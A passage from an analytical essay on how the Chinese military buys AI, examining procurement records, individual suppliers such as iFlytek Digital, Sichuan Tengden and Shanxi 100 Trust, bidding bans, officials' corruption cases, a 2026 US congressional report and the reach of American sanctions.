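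State-owned companies and their institutes placed at least 98 of the 343 orders, or more than a quarter. A private company that won one of these orders sold to a defence contractor and only indirectly, if at all, to the military. For 2023–24, McFaul and colleagues report that the buyer was usually the PLA and less often a state-owned defence company. They do not separate the department's purchases from those of the services.

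The department may have a larger role as a host of procurement notices. The 2020 collection combines public, confidential and secret notices with lists of equipment requirements. This mix closely resembles what appears on the weapons procurement website that the department runs. That the records came from this website is an inference, because Fedasiuk and colleagues describe them only by their publishers. Judging by volume, the DeepSeek contracts came from a different source. Cheung and Lau put their source, which they call the PLA Procurement Portal, at around 25,000 notices a day, while the 2020 collection had 66,207 in eight months. The portal is probably the PLA's general procurement network.

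CSET describes its sources for 2023–24 only as publicly available procurement documents. Many are announcements of planned purchases or requests for price quotations, which would fit the general network but could also have come from the department's own site. Award notices on both sites name the winner but don't list its certificates, so they are little help in judging how the department's rules affect which companies sell AI to the PLA.

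## What single companies and punishments show

Award notices show which company won a contract, but not who owns the company or how it behaved afterwards. Other records provide some of this information for three suppliers: iFlytek Digital, Sichuan Tengden and Shanxi 100 Trust.

### iFlytek Digital

iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor in the 2023–24 notices, began as a subsidiary of iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition and translation software. iFlytek also helped develop China's first mass system for automatically recognising and monitoring voices, and took a large part in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. In late 2019 the US government put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations named there.

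iFlytek reportedly gave up its shares in the subsidiary in 2021. McFaul and colleagues cite evidence that the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. The separated company went on to win 20 contracts in two years. One was for a system to process and translate speech, a short step from iFlytek's civilian products. Another was for decision-support software, which is closer to the work of a military headquarters.

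The sale changed the company's legal position more than the people behind it. McFaul and colleagues still class it as nontraditional, although iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The American sanctions may have prompted the separation. Secrecy clearance may also have been a reason, because a company owned by a few Chinese executives can prove more easily than a public company's subsidiary that it meets the limits on foreign investment. Both explanations are guesses based on the timing and the rules.

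### Sichuan Tengden

Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA the TB-001, a combat drone that the Rocket Force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying a complete military system. Tengden also won six AI-related contracts in 2023–24.

But Tengden had ties to the state and the defence industry. Its founder had been a deputy director and deputy chief engineer at the Chengdu design institute of AVIC, the state aircraft conglomerate, where he helped design two fighter jets. He set up Tengden in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon invested heavily in it. The company has since signed cooperation agreements with several defence organisations.

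McFaul and colleagues present Tengden as a model of what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion. The company is better evidence that engineers from the state industry can set up a rival supplier than that a civilian technology company can move into weapons. The 2010 licensing measures require a production licence for products such as complete combat drones, so Tengden very probably went through reviews by SASTIND and the military that most AI software suppliers avoid.

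### Shanxi 100 Trust

Shanxi 100 Trust, a supplier of Huawei-based hardware that won one of the largest DeepSeek contracts, has 266 employees and is located in a coal-mining province. According to Cheung and Lau, it is the only wholly private company in a national programme to replace foreign information technology with Chinese products. Its large civilian customers include state-owned finance companies. Its contracts with defence buyers, including the PLA and the state conglomerate CASC, are worth tens of millions of yuan and appear to bring in a significant share of its revenue.

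On 8 February 2026 the procurement department of the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's branch for cyber operations, announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified materials in a bid. The penalty, a one-year ban from all military procurement, also covers the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid. Charles Sun (2026), a policy analyst, described the case in his Diplomat article *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*.

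The company's clearance for classified work concerned the protection of secrets and did not guarantee honest bids. Sun reports that the company's offence was falsifying bid documents. He sees the penalty as evidence that demand for military AI exceeds the supply of working products and that companies are tempted to overstate what they can do. That may be right, but a company can also falsify bid documents by inventing past contracts or staff qualifications while selling servers that work.

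Other penalties support this more cautious reading. SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports that Natto Thoughts, a threat-intelligence group, found at least 21 penalties against cybersecurity companies between 2021 and 2026. The penalties were for misconduct in bidding, not for product failures. The PLA uses three levels of sanction: a private warning list, a suspension list for confirmed but limited violations, and a public blacklist for serious ones.

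In 2024 the PLA suspended a subsidiary of TopSec, a large maker of security software, from certain services for three years over alleged collusion on an army contract. It later extended the suspension to every branch, and in January 2026, after a two-year investigation, banned the subsidiary for life. Another company on the list, Westone, belongs to the state-owned CETC, so the problem is not limited to private companies. Natto Thoughts links the increase in penalties to 2024 rules on competitive bidding and to the new Cyberspace Force, which was responsible for six of the cases.

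The Equipment Development Department is less visible here. Its inspection standard covers this kind of misconduct, but the Cyberspace Force announced the ban on 100 Trust, and the PLA's general procurement website belongs to a different department. *Zero Tolerance in Military Hospital Procurement* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2026) places that site under the Logistics Support Department. It also describes how the March 2026 suspensions of four drug companies extended to other businesses that the companies' legal representatives controlled or managed. An owner cannot escape this kind of penalty simply by bidding through a second company.

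### Sun's explanation of who wins

Sun argues that two traits decide which private companies repeatedly win the PLA's AI contracts. One is dependence on computing power that the state controls. American export controls have made Nvidia's chips hard to obtain, so companies seeking government work have turned to Huawei's. Sun thinks this dependence gives them a reason to prove their political reliability, and military contracts are a visible way to do that. The other is speed. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the advantage goes to the company that adapts one and delivers a working system first.

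He adds that the purge of senior officers has helped such companies. He thinks suppliers that relied on long relationships with officials have lost their contacts, while those that compete on speed have less to lose.

The only company Sun examines in any detail, 100 Trust, fits the first trait better than the second. It depends on Huawei, but its known defence sales, which Sun calls "integration contracts", are of hardware, so they are little evidence of how fast it can adapt a model. Sun's other example is a DeepSeek-based system at Xi'an Technological University that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task its developers thought would take human planners 48 hours. That is the software's running speed, which doesn't show how fast a private company can deliver it.

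The other two companies fit his account poorly. iFlytek Digital won its 20 contracts in 2023–24, mostly before DeepSeek's rise, and could draw on years of work on speech. Tengden had a founder from the state aircraft industry and money from regional governments, the kinds of connection that Sun expects to matter less. Both cases show that private companies can win military work in other ways, though neither disproves a theory about the DeepSeek contracts of 2025.

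Dependence on Huawei may also be too common to distinguish winning bidders from losing ones. If most bidders for government work have had to adopt its chips, the losing bidders use them too. Sun would need to compare the two groups. He also overstates the evidence he borrows from Cheung and Lau's article, which he says draws on "hundreds" of procurement documents when they reported dozens.

The evidence for speed is better, because many PLA requests set short delivery deadlines. But the buying process can still be slow. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest, summarises an August 2026 South China Morning Post article in which an employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained of long procurement cycles and strict cost control, which make it hard for private companies to fund long-term research. A small company that can work quickly may therefore still struggle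 to survive the wait for a contract.

Military users also want to test what they buy. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at a PLA artillery academy who found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms and its V3 model prone to unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. A supplier that delivers quickly would still have to satisfy such critics. The purge could just as easily push nervous officials towards a state-owned supplier, because its failure would be easier to excuse.

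### Contact and contract: the congressional report of November 2026

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models on 20 November 2026. Their seven-month investigation mainly examined why American companies use these models. The report also covers the PLA's interest in them, with findings on purchasing records and visits by people linked to the military.

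Purchasing records show that the military also sought models from companies other than DeepSeek. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), in October 2024 it sought to run the GLM models of Zhipu, a Beijing developer, on a military office network. In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command information system that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek. In a May request for help developing software and AI agents, it named four model families, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had to work on an internal network with no internet access. In July it sought help with medical records and clinical decisions in one notice, and in another it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

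The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Like the earlier DeepSeek tenders, these requests are not evidence of a contract with any developer. In the American half of the investigation, Airbnb ran customised Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States, and told the committees that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. A military unit could also use these models without paying the developer or signing an agreement with it.

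The committees reported visits only to Zhipu. They said people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Cyberspace Force had been to the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

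The committees presented this finding of contact separately from the purchasing records, and IANS's account does not link the visits to the GLM request of 2024 or to any sale. Since the bureau could have downloaded Zhipu's open models without visiting, the repeated visits suggest that it wanted something more, perhaps technical help or early access. They could also have concerned security or recruitment. The evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh because the investigation drew partly on classified briefings, as Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

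The visits matter more now that Zhipu can build more capable models. While on the Entity List, Zhipu developed its newest model, which an American standards agency found to be the most capable at cyber operations of any open-weight model released so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

### Corruption among the buyers

Officials on the buying side have committed crimes too. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department publicly asked for tips about procurement corruption since October 2017. Li Shangfu had become the department's director shortly before October 2017 and was defence minister by the time of the appeal. He soon disappeared from public view. The government dismissed him in October 2023 and the Communist Party expelled him in June 2024, according to JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* (2026).

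On 7 May 2026 a military court sentenced Li to death with a two-year reprieve for taking and offering bribes, as Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026) reported. China rarely carries out such sentences. The publicity was unusual. Gunnell, in *Corruption and PLA Generals*, dates the last public bribery conviction of a PLA general to 2019.

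Li's predecessor at the department, Zhang Youxia, was China's highest-ranking general when investigators detained him in January 2026. His removal and another general's in August left the state's Central Military Commission, which once had seven members, with only two active ones, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In September the party leadership approved Zhang's expulsion and sent his case to military prosecutors. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators accused him of taking bribes in return for promotions. Chinascope mentions unconfirmed speculation that Li's bribes went to Zhang.

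The department's first two directors have therefore both fallen in bribery cases, though the reported accusation against Zhang concerns promotions, not equipment. The case closest to the certificates involves a civilian regulator. In August 2026 a court jailed Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy director of SASTIND, for ten years for taking more than 55 million yuan (about $8 million) between 2008 and 2025. Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026) reports that he used his positions to help people with "administrative approvals and equity investments". The reported verdict does not specify which approvals, so it does not prove that he sold production licences, but it does suggest that some applicants had an advantage not visible in the published rules.

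### Can sanctions reach small suppliers?

Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions that McFaul and colleagues identified are not under US sanctions. Many of the companies are small, young and obscure, which is reason enough for American officials to have missed them. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* takes the lack of sanctions as a sign that China is deliberately using such companies to deceive foreign customers, but the evidence does not show intent.

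Recent American measures have mostly affected large groups. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Since 30 June the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*. This does not affect a company like 100 Trust if it sells only in China. China restricted 56 American entities two weeks later, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), so even a listing with little effect on the PLA may prompt retaliation.

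Sun doubts that the Entity List can do much better. If Washington lists a small company, its owner can dissolve it and register the same team under another name. A company that already builds on Huawei's chips also loses less when it is cut off from American ones. But the list can name individuals as well as companies, and the PLA's own bans show that a penalty can follow an owner. Sanctions would also do more harm to a supplier with business abroad, such as the drone maker JOUAV, which won 12 of the PLA's AI-related contracts and advertises sales to customers in 40 countries.

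Broader restrictions would affect more suppliers but also more harmless work. Of the 51 universities that won at least two of the contracts, 14 had a "medium" or "low" risk rating from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and many of the civilian universities have partnerships in the United States and Europe. After a congressional report in 2024, the University of Michigan ended a partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket limits on working with Chinese universities could disrupt productive research and weaken American science, and they want restrictions based on evidence about particular organisations.

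That approach works better for companies that sell directly to the PLA, because award notices name them. It does little about open models, which an unlisted integrator can download whether or not the developer is under sanctions. It also depends on records that are becoming harder to obtain. China has restricted foreign access to its company registers and court records, and Sun expects that it could restrict military procurement notices next.
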